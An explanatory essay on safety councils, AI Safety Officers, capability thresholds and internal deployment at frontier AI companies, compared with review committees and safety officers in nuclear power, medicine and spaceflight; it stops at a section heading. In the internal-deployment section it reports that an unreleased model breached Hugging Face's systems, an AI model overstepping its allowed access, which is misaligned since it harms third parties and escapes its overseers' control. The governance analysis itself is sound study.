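# Safety council charters and the AI Safety Officer in companies that deploy advanced AI

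## What a safety council and an AI Safety Officer do

A safety council is a standing body of managers or company directors that reviews a company's high-risk decisions about AI under a written charter. The charter sets out the council's purpose, membership, powers and procedures. An AI Safety Officer is the executive who runs the company's safety process between meetings and brings matters to the council. Titles vary, so readers have to identify both by their duties. For example, OpenAI calls its council the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic calls its officer the Responsible Scaling Officer.

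Safety councils and the role of AI Safety Officer developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build these models accept that some of them could help people make biological weapons or break into protected computer systems. Someone in the company has to judge whether a new model could give this kind of help and, if so, whether anyone outside the company should be allowed to use it.

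### Who can take the decision

OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026 over a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, Astra was the company's first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Both network defenders and criminals want such a model. OpenAI had to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards.

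Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company used to classify Astra, technical staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. A companion Safeguards Report covers how the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The research team that trained the model knows it best, but does not make the decision alone.

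Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stricter conditions. The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee may review the decision and demand reports, and the full board may reverse it. These rules date from April 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting them because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company had first outlined years before, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

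People at each higher level know less about the model but have more authority and are further removed from the launch. A director cannot interpret test results as well as a researcher can, but does not have a product to ship.

The decision can also be a yes with conditions. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI designed to find security holes and test how attackers could use them, also received the Critical rating, and in November 2026 the company released it only to a few customers whose identities it had checked. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

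### Delegation, charters and the power to bind

A company's directors have the final say over its management, but they meet only periodically and leave most of the business to the chief executive. They can also delegate a defined part of their powers to a committee of directors, as boards routinely do with the oversight of accounts. The board normally passes a resolution and adopts a charter for the committee, which then acts in the board's name within those limits. The board remains responsible for the result and can take the powers back. For example, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee as an independent board committee.

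A council of managers gets its powers from the chief executive, who can usually withdraw them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks the chair.

In either case, the charter states what the body can do. AI Council Toolkit's *Charter*, an unsigned template for companies in general, has headings for purpose, scope, authority, accountability, membership, meetings and yearly review. It says that councils without a charter drift because nobody is sure who belongs or whether the decisions count. The authority section lists the rights to approve a use of AI, approve it with conditions, pass it up to an executive or the board, block it, and recommend policy.

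Most of the argument about safety councils is about the right to block. An advisory body gives an opinion that the person it advises may disregard, while a binding body can refuse, and its refusal holds until a higher authority overturns it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory on releases. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". But the group does have the final word on some questions earlier in the review. It approves the company's threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and in doubtful cases it decides whether the framework covers a model at all.

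This arrangement has some advantages. One identifiable person is responsible for the outcome and can act quickly when a danger appears. Advice can also carry weight if someone writes it down. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, within limits for highly sensitive information. If the chief executive overrules the group, there is therefore a record that the board committee can review. But the committee may not review it, and the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the directors each time the chief executive overrules the group.

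A body called a "council" can have only advisory power. In December 2025, OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with its teams (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). Such a group is useful, but it does not provide a check on a launch.

Anthropic requires its management to get approval for one kind of decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. When its case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk (how much its model adds to the dangers that other developers' models already pose), the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that Anthropic created.

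### The officer and the three lines

A council that meets periodically depends on someone to prepare its papers, chase missing test results and notice when a project has missed its review. Anthropic gives this work to a Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to maintain the post in the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the 2026 version keeps the officer in charge of compliance, alongside an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations.

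OpenAI divides the work among several roles. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness, a Chief Information Security Officer, a Chief Compliance Officer and a General Counsel among those who may propose changes to it. The legal department manages the revisions. It is hard for an outsider to tell from that list who serves as the AI Safety Officer.

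Risk managers in many industries sort such roles into three lines. The first line is the people who run the activity, which in an AI company includes the engineers who train a model, test it and install the filters that block requests for help with weapons. The second line oversees the risk. For example, an AI Safety Officer might ask whether the engineers who reported a reassuring test result tried hard enough to draw out the model's full abilities. The third line is internal auditors, who need to be able to report to the board without going through management. An auditor might check whether the council had complete reports before each of six past releases. A council of managers belongs in the second line with the officer, while a board committee oversees all three lines and should hear from each.

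A company can eliminate its second line in a reorganisation, or appear to. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders could better judge such a dispute if a published charter named the officer, the staff and the people whose consent the company needs before changing either.

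Internal audit is the least visible of the three in the published AI documents. OpenAI's list of decision-makers under the Preparedness Framework includes no internal auditor. At Anthropic, an outside party does audit work by reviewing the company's compliance with its main procedural commitments once a year.

### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and internal deployment

The officer and the council cannot examine everything, so they need a rule for which models to review. Companies put that rule in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that had proposed such frameworks, reported that twelve companies had one by March 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, eight described conditions under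 which they would halt a deployment, and seven described conditions for halting development. METR added that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or review. OpenAI uses two, called High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The thresholds are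 meant for harms as severe as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For legal purposes OpenAI uses a much lower bar, and its Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Fixing thresholds in advance lets a company work out its response before it has a finished model and a reason to hurry. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended defining thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that such tests would probably not catch every risk reliably.

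Later decisions support that concession. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that the model had not. Companies need a council because someone has to weigh incomplete evidence, and it matters a good deal who does this.

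A model can also cause harm before release. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release, for instance as an agent that writes the company's software. The UK government warned in 2023 that a high-risk model could do harm at this stage, or if someone stole it. The Free Press Journal reported that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That August, OpenAI wrote about its monitoring and said it had considered internal deployments of frontier models and large training runs its riskiest work. It kept many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards for each.

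The published frameworks cover internal use only in part. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers an internal agent if it substantially advances the capability frontier. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models when the company determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In both cases, the developer first judges whether a model meets the test. A council whose charter covers models only from public release would have had no authority over the model that broke into Hugging Face.

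### The difference from an ordinary AI committee

Many companies that have never trained a model also have an AI council or AI governance committee. It usually considers whether the company should use a given tool. The AI Council Toolkit template covers systems the organisation develops, buys or operates, employees' use of generative AI, and automated decisions that affect customers or the public. In a typical case, a recruitment department would want to buy software that ranks applicants. The committee would ask about discrimination, privacy and the vendor's contract, and it could reject the software.

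Refusal at that point protects the applicants, but the vendor still sells the software elsewhere. A frontier council can keep a dangerous capability from reaching the public, and the people at risk may have no dealings with the company. No vendor has tested the model beforehand, so the council must rely on the company's own experiments or on outside assessors. A company that buys a frontier model and gives it control over hospital systems or a power network falls between the two cases, because it didn't create the model's capabilities but does decide which systems they can affect.

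The template gives an ordinary committee the right to block, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks, though a template is not evidence of what companies do. A good part of the difference in power is probably because a company loses far less by refusing a purchase than by holding back a flagship model.

### Why companies separate safety from product decisions

A model earns revenue only once it is released, and product managers and competitors have launch dates to meet. Rushing to meet them can make safety tests less reliable. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The change is defensible, but it also shows how deadlines can affect the quality of evidence, which is a reason to have someone without a launch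 date judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

Thresholds also give the people who classify a model a motive to find that it falls just short, if they bear the consequences of the classification. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund relate that the company itself came to argue that this gave it an incentive not to make the declaration.

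Separating reviewers from product teams can shield them from a product deadline, but not from competitive pressure, which affects the whole company, including its directors. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that a developer who stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones, though it can still choose to pause. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

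The basic doubt about the whole design is therefore whether a company can check itself. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed to do broader outside review. In April 2026 it partly addressed the criticism by authorising the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Outsiders also grade companies uninvited. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but such grades cannot stop a release.

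In 2023, the UK government recommended both internal accountability and external verification, and internal accountability is still worth keeping despite doubts about self-review. Williams and Freund had reservations, but they wanted Anthropic to require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would make the company meaningfully more accountable and be a relatively small burden.

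## Safety review committees in nuclear power, medicine and spaceflight

Nuclear plants, hospitals, drug companies and NASA set up committees to check their own work long before AI companies had to. Most of these committees can only advise. Their failures are well documented because accidents in these fields lead to public inquiries. The lack of power to block a decision explains only some of the failures. Some committees received evidence that understated the problems, and others had the right facts but did not argue for them forcefully. In 1986, nobody invited safety staff to the teleconference held the night before the Challenger launch to discuss whether to go ahead.

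### On-site and off-site review at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and expects each operator to review its own decisions in several layers. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981), a guide for the staff who judge licence applications, describes a first review by plant employees from several disciplines. They review proposed changes to systems or procedures, tests, experiments, and unplanned events that matter for safety, then document the review and send the results to management. A body independent of the operating organisation then examines the same kind of activity.

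After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC added an independent safety engineering group. It has at least five full-time engineers who work at the plant but report to a senior technical official elsewhere in the company, outside the management chain for power production. They look for ways to improve safety, check that operators and maintenance crews do their work correctly, and advise management at least once a month.

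The plan takes its quorum rule from an industry standard, ANSI N18.7, which requires a majority of the independent review committee's members or their alternates, with the chair or a deputy present. People with line responsibility for running the plant may make up only a minority of that quorum.

On-site committees advise, and the model technical specifications that the NRC once attached to plant licences left the final word with the plant superintendent. But if the superintendent disagreed with the committee, a company vice president and the off-site committee had to receive written notice within 24 hours. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for its Safety Advisory Group.

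### Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Beside it they found a cavity that ran through more than six inches of steel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and corroded the lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for that purpose, was holding in the pressurised water. The audit office of the US Congress called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

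The effects of the leak had been visible for years. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, coolant leakage from unidentified sources rose about tenfold in the last four months of 1998. Staff repaired one known source in 1999, yet leakage stayed at three to five times its earlier average. Boric acid clogged the coolers for the air around the reactor, and workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Radiation monitor filters that staff had been changing monthly sometimes needed changing daily. From May 1999 the filters also collected fine rust, which a laboratory suggested was probably produced by a very small steam leak.

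Managers dealt with each symptom as it came up by having the coolers washed, moving the monitors' air sampling points and installing extra filters. During the refuelling outage of spring 2000, an inspection camera got stuck in the deposits on the lid, and people on the videotape talked of "mountains" of boron. Workers washed some of it off, but after the first day someone removed the cleaning equipment without consulting the engineer who led the job. The crew put the lid back on schedule with acid still on it.

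In 2001 the company's off-site committee, the Nuclear Review Board, noted that an active coolant leak was fouling the air coolers, which the plant's staff already knew. The NRC task force found that outside reviewers had noticed the long history of leaks but had not put the symptoms together. The important question was what the acid was doing to the steel. To ask it, the board would have had to connect the clogged coolers, the rust in the filters and the crust on the lid.

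The board also tended to be absent during outages, when the reactor is shut down and people can inspect the lid. Lew Myers, the operating company's chief operating officer, said at a public meeting with the regulator that the board met routinely but that the company did not usually bring members in during outages because staff were too busy (transcript in NRC, 2002). He said the company was now considering doing so.

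The plant's other reviewers did no better. Quality auditors praised the engineers for their persistence in cleaning the lid thoroughly in 2000, but they relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid or the videotapes. The independent safety engineering group examined the response to the leaks in 1999 and judged it appropriate overall. It listed some weaknesses, but the NRC task force could not connect them to any later improvement.

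The company also asked the group whether it could postpone cutting larger access openings, which would have let people inspect and clean the middle of the lid. Engineers had first proposed the openings in 1990, and managers deferred them at least eleven times from 1994 onward. The group was uneasy and asked whether the work could happen sooner, but it agreed to the delay. When NRC officials heard this in 2002, the chairman of their oversight panel remarked that even the independent group had a production focus. The company had disbanded the group in 2000 and given its functions to the quality department.

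These failures owed much to a lack of resources. The engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. Employees were often assigned to solve the problems they reported, so they did not always report them. The company's rules were also loose. Each plant had a board to review how staff investigated and corrected faults, but a company-wide procedure let each plant decide how to run it. A manager who had served on the board at the Beaver Valley plant said that it met weekly and read many minor reports, while the one at Davis-Besse met about once a month and read mainly the major ones. If a charter does not set how often a committee meets or how detailed its reviews are, committees with the same name can operate quite differently.

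The NRC task force criticized its own agency just as harshly. Resident inspectors and their supervisor had known about the leakage for years. Regional officials considered Davis-Besse a good performer and were occupied with other plants. One senior inspector learned of acid on the lid in the spring of 2000 and did not tell his supervisor. The regulator had power that the internal reviewers lacked. In late 2001 it prepared an order to shut the plant down by 31 December so that workers could inspect the nozzles, but then accepted the company's case for running until 16 February. After the discovery, it kept the reactor shut while it examined the repairs and the management. Its inspectors sat in on a meeting of the review board. They also declined to close an item on the restart checklist because a staff survey had more negative answers than one eight months earlier (NRC, 2004).

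### Radiation safety committees in hospitals

Hospitals use radioactive material every day, so their committees oversee routine work more than single large decisions. The NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, section 35.24 of its regulations, requires a hospital licensed for two or more of certain higher-risk uses to have a radiation safety committee. These uses include therapy with radioactive drugs, implants of radioactive sources, and machines that treat patients with a sealed source. The committee oversees every use of radioactive material that the licence permits.

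The NRC rule requires the committee to include an authorised user for each type of use, usually a physician whom the licence allows to use the material. It also requires the radiation safety officer, someone from the nursing service, and a manager who is neither the officer nor a user of the material. The hospital may add others. Florida Administrative Code's *Radiation Safety Committee* sets a minimum of four people and adds someone experienced in measuring radioactive material and protecting people from it, such as a physicist. The nursing seat is notable because nurses look after patients who have radioactive material in their bodies and have no stake in how many treatments a department sells.

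Section 35.24 does not mention a quorum. Until 2002, the NRC's rules required a quorum of half the members, including the radiation safety officer and management's representative, and a meeting at least every quarter. The agency then left such details to hospitals. The section defines the committee's powers less clearly than its membership. Management, not the committee, must give written approval for licence applications, new users and certain programme changes, and the radiation safety officer must have enough authority to stop unsafe operations.

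A committee with these members can still fail to act. In 2009 Walt Bogdanich of *The New York Times* reported that a team at the veterans' hospital in Philadelphia had botched 92 of 116 prostate cancer treatments over more than six years, many by placing radioactive seeds wrongly. For about a year, the team kept implanting seeds while the equipment for checking the dose was broken. According to Bogdanich, the hospital's radiation safety committee knew about the broken equipment and took no action. The committee needed no special power to find the fault, but it had no rule requiring implants to stop when the dose couldn't be checked.

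### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

In a large drug trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the new drug and who the comparison treatment. Somebody still has to check whether the drug is harming people, or working so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the comparison group. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes a small committee that reviews the accumulating results and advises the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer. US regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent, but sponsors commonly appoint one when a trial measures death or serious illness.

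A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has clinicians who know the disease, at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. It receives reports on recruitment, side effects, deaths and the main outcome, broken down by treatment. Its charter sets out the meeting schedule, the form of these reports, who may see them and how the committee will handle conflicts of interest. The FDA sets no quorum for decisions. Under a widely used charter template, which the DAMOCLES study group published in 2005, each trial states its own quorum in advance.

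Committee meetings have an open session and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and the investigators can discuss recruitment, data quality and news from other studies. They leave before the closed session, where only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the analysis see the results by treatment. A sponsor that saw these results could change the trial to suit its product. Doctors who heard that one treatment was ahead might stop enrolling patients, and the trial might never reach a reliable answer.

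Conflict-of-interest rules protect a review committee's judgement. For committees that monitor clinical trials, the FDA advises against members who have a serious financial interest in the outcome or are enrolling patients in the trial as investigators. It also warns about intellectual conflicts, such as when a scientist has publicly championed the drug. It prefers that the statistician who prepares the interim results be independent of the sponsor, because that person knows everything the committee knows.

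#### Stopping boundaries over five looks

Checking trial data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the drug has no effect and the committee tests the data five times by that standard, the chance that at least one test looks significant is about 14%. A committee that stopped the trial at the first good result would too often conclude that a useless drug works.

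Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979, which was to demand overwhelming evidence early and nearly ordinary evidence at the end. The committee measures the difference between the groups with a score called *z*, the observed difference divided by the size of difference that chance typically produces. A single test at the 5% level needs a *z* of 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary at look *k* is

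*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

The constant 2.04 keeps the total risk of a false alarm across all five looks at 5%. At the first look the boundary is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. A score that extreme would occur by chance only about five times in a million.

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients, half on the new drug and half on standard care, and counts deaths. The committee reviews the results each time another 200 patients finish.

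| Look | Patients so far | Deaths, standard care | Deaths, new drug | Score (*z*) | Boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 16 | 2.35 | 4.56 | Continue |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 38 | 2.56 | 3.23 | Continue |
| 3 | 600 | 90 | 58 | 3.03 | 2.63 | Boundary crossed |
| 4 | 800 | – | – | – | 2.28 | – |
| 5 | 1,000 | – | – | – | 2.04 | – |

At the first look, almost twice as many patients have died on standard care as on the drug, a significant difference by an ordinary test. The committee lets the trial continue because results from small samples vary widely. By the third look, the gap in death rates has narrowed from 14 percentage points to just under 11, but it is based on three times as many patients, and the score passes the stopping boundary. The committee would then normally recommend stopping the trial so that everyone can have the drug.

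If the drug works, some patients who died on standard care between the first and third looks might have lived had the trial stopped earlier. The stopping boundary fixes this trade-off between speed and certainty before anyone knows which drug is ahead. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm, since few people would want it to continue until it proved beyond doubt that a drug kills. They also treat the boundaries as guidelines, because an unexpected side effect may justify stopping even when no boundary covers it.

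#### Why the committee advises

The committee makes recommendations, but the sponsor decides whether to follow them because US regulations hold the sponsor responsible for the trial. A sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk to patients must end the study, even if the committee recommends continuing. The sponsor may also know things the committee does not, such as results from another trial or a fault in manufacturing.

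However, a sponsor that ignores the recommendation takes a considerable risk. The FDA and the ethics boards that approved the trial ask to be told of safety recommendations, and either can halt the research. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial. The trial's committee objected, writing to the company and to government health agencies that the figures might be out of date, and one of the agencies made the concern public. Within days AstraZeneca published a figure of 76%. The committee had no power over the company's press releases, but it knew the data and could alert agencies that the company could not ignore.

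In a trial of the painkiller Vioxx for its manufacturer, Merck, the safety committee saw in late 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on the comparison drug, naproxen. The committee let the trial continue. The trial's purpose was to study the stomach, and the difference might have arisen because naproxen protected the heart. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair had held Merck stock. Nobody can show that the stock affected the decision, and the scientific question was unresolved in 1999, but conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent such doubts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed a risk to the heart.

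### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's shuttle program is in one way the closest precedent for an AI company, because the agency reviewed its own launches and no outside regulator licensed them. Before each flight, a Flight Readiness Review went up through four levels, from the contractors to headquarters. Contractors and project managers certified that their hardware was fit to fly and reported open problems. A Mission Management Team handled anything new in the last two days before launch. The process relied more on named managers' signatures than on a quorum or a vote.

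On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the severe cold in the forecast would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster sections. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F. NASA managers on the call challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat" and think as a manager. The company then withdrew its objection, although its own engineers protested. A seal failed, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

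Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, that NASA normally made contractors prove their hardware was ready. That night he felt Thiokol had to prove it was not, and it couldn't. Because the evidence was too incomplete to prove either case, the change in the burden of proof decided the matter.

Better analysis would have helped the engineers. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission (1986) also counted the flights without damage. It found heat damage to the seals on three of the twenty flights with seals at 66°F or above, and on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below. NASA had had years to find this pattern, while the engineers had a few hours to find it and persuade a sceptical customer.

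The commission also found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call, and that the senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about Thiokol's original advice. Like the review board at Davis-Besse, these officials had formal responsibility but received a filtered account.

A similar failure occurred seventeen years later. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers who regarded foam strikes as a familiar maintenance problem did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it safe. They had little chance of proving it unsafe without pictures. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, killing seven people.

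The board attributed part of the problem to shuttle managers' power to waive technical requirements while also being responsible for cost and schedule. More than 3,200 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew were flying under waivers. The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would be responsible for the requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

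A review committee reacts to the papers a project submits. The authority would go further by holding the standard itself, so a project could not depart from it without asking. NASA set up a version of the idea and then revised it. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching Discovery over concerns about foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight returned safely. That does not prove he was right, but he knew about the objections and took public responsibility for the decision, which nobody at his level had been able to do in 1986.

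### What carries over to AI

An AI company can copy the procedural parts of these committees fairly directly. It can list the decisions that must come to the council, as nuclear plants do for tests and changes, and require written notice to the directors whenever an executive overrules the council. It can easily hold closed sessions without the product team. It can just as easily require some members to read raw test transcripts themselves, a rule the auditors at Davis-Besse would not have met. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date can decide on waivers from safety requirements.

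A council can place the burden of proof on those seeking approval for a frontier model by asking for a reasoned case that the remaining risk is below a stated level, and refusing approval if they fail to make it. If it demanded proof that the model is harmless, it would never approve anything, because nobody can prove that. OpenAI already leans toward this approach when it classifies models whose risk level is uncertain.

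Stopping boundaries from clinical trials transfer least well to AI, although they resemble capability thresholds in that both are limits set before the results arrive. O'Brien and Fleming's formula works because a trial has one main outcome, a count of patients and a known pattern of chance variation. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and a poor test may miss an ability altogether. The warning about repeated looks at the data still applies. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in twenty, and a team runs five independent versions and reports only the most reassuring result, the chance of a false clearance rises to about 23%. A council should therefore see every test the company ran.

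Well-established measures can also be misleading. The licence at Davis-Besse allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the plant stayed under that limit for years while acid ate through the reactor lid. AI companies have no limit as well founded as that one, so their councils have reason to follow trends and odd results as well as scores near a threshold.

The older committees also had more time because what they reviewed changed slowly or not at all. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years. An AI company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it more freedom to act within weeks of an approval. Unless the approval names the version and the permitted uses, and lapses when either changes, it will then cover a system the council did not review.

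Companies cannot supply their own licensing regulator. The NRC could keep Davis-Besse shut until it was satisfied, and the FDA can halt a trial. Executives therefore have more reason to take internal objections seriously, because if they ignore one they may have to explain the decision to a regulator that can close the operation. Most AI companies face no regulator with that power over the release of a model. Regulators can also miss problems, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse when it overlooked the same symptoms as the company's review board. Still, an AI council that copies the advisory role of a trial committee is in a much weaker position than that committee if it has no equivalent of the FDA behind it.

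## Safety officers in radiation, transport, banking and data protection

A review committee may meet once a month or once a quarter, while hospitals treat patients and airlines fly every day. Regulators in several fields therefore require a named person to oversee safety between meetings. Some of these officers can halt work on their own judgement, but others have little more than the right to be heard by the chief executive.

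The posts differ most in their stop authority, the power to halt an activity without first getting approval. The table compares seven posts. "Not stated" means the rule creating the post does not settle the point, though company policy or another law may. CFR is the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of US government agencies.

| Post | Who appoints | Reports to | May stop | Protection |
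|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer (10 CFR 35.24) | Hospital management; the officer accepts in writing | Not stated | Unsafe operations | Written authority, time and resources; nothing on dismissal |
| Airline director of safety (14 CFR 119.65) | The airline | Not stated; official guidance recommends the chief executive | Not stated | Airline must tell the regulator of a change or vacancy within 10 days |
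| Airline accountable executive (14 CFR Part 5) | The airline | Not stated | Any operation, as final authority | Not stated; controls money and staff |
| Shipping company's designated person ashore (ISM Code, section 4) | The company | Direct access to the highest level of management | Not stated; the ship's master decides | Company must provide adequate resources |
| Bank chief risk officer (12 CFR 252.33) | The bank's holding company | Both the board's risk committee and the chief executive | Not stated; oversees risk limits | Pay must be consistent with an objective view of risk |
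| Data protection officer (GDPR, Articles 37–39) | The organisation that handles the data | Highest level of management | Nothing; advises and monitors | No instructions; no dismissal or penalty for doing the job |
| Range safety officer (US government launch ranges) | The command that runs the range | The same command | A rocket in flight | Usually works for a different organisation from the rocket's owner |

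Only the range safety officer normally works for someone other than the organisation whose activity they may have to stop. The others are checking an employer that controls their pay and promotion.

### Stopping a treatment or a rocket

Under the NRC rule, a hospital's radiation safety officer agrees in writing to be responsible for the radiation protection programme, and the hospital sets out the officer's duties and authority in writing. The hospital must keep both documents, signed by the officer and management, for as long as it holds its licence, according to NRC's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs*. If a senior physician objects to an order to stop a treatment, the officer can show the physician management's signed statement of the officer's authority.

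The hospital must also give the officer enough time, resources and organisational freedom to find problems, stop unsafe operations, start or recommend corrections and confirm that they took place. The officer may delegate tasks to associates but remains responsible. A qualified stand-in with the same powers may serve for up to 60 days a year.

The officer needs enough technical knowledge to understand most of the work and independent authority to stop it, but does not have to know more than the people doing it. According to NRC guidance in the Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?*, nobody can be an expert in everything a broad programme does.

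Section 35.24 doesn't specify who the officer reports to or protect the officer from dismissal. A separate NRC rule bans retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns, but an employee usually has to invoke it after the retaliation has happened. The officer's authority also doesn't help if nobody uses it. The veterans' hospital in Philadelphia had to give its officer the same authority, but the botched seed implants continued.

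A range safety officer has a narrower job and a much clearer rule for when to act. Before a launch, analysts draw lines on a map around populated areas. During the flight, a computer keeps calculating where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped at that instant. If this impact point is about to cross a line, the officer sends a radio command that sets off explosives on the rocket, ending the thrust so that the debris falls on the safe side of the line.

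The lines must allow for reaction time. If the impact point is moving towards a coast at 2 kilometres per second, and the officer and equipment need three seconds to respond, the point travels another 6 kilometres before the thrust ends. The line must therefore lie at least 6 kilometres offshore, plus the distance debris might scatter.

When Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 110 seconds after launch. In September 2021 the range at Vandenberg in California destroyed Firefly's first Alpha rocket after it lost an engine and then went out of control. The officer doesn't have to weigh the value of the mission against the danger, because the range did so when it drew the lines.

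On many newer rockets, an onboard computer applies the lines without waiting for a person. The method still depends on working equipment. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the computer fired the explosives, but the rocket held together for roughly another 40 seconds.

US commercial launch rules also require a safety official inside the launch company. That official may examine all of the company's safety operations and has direct access to the mission director, but the mission director gives the final approval to launch.

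### Airlines and ships

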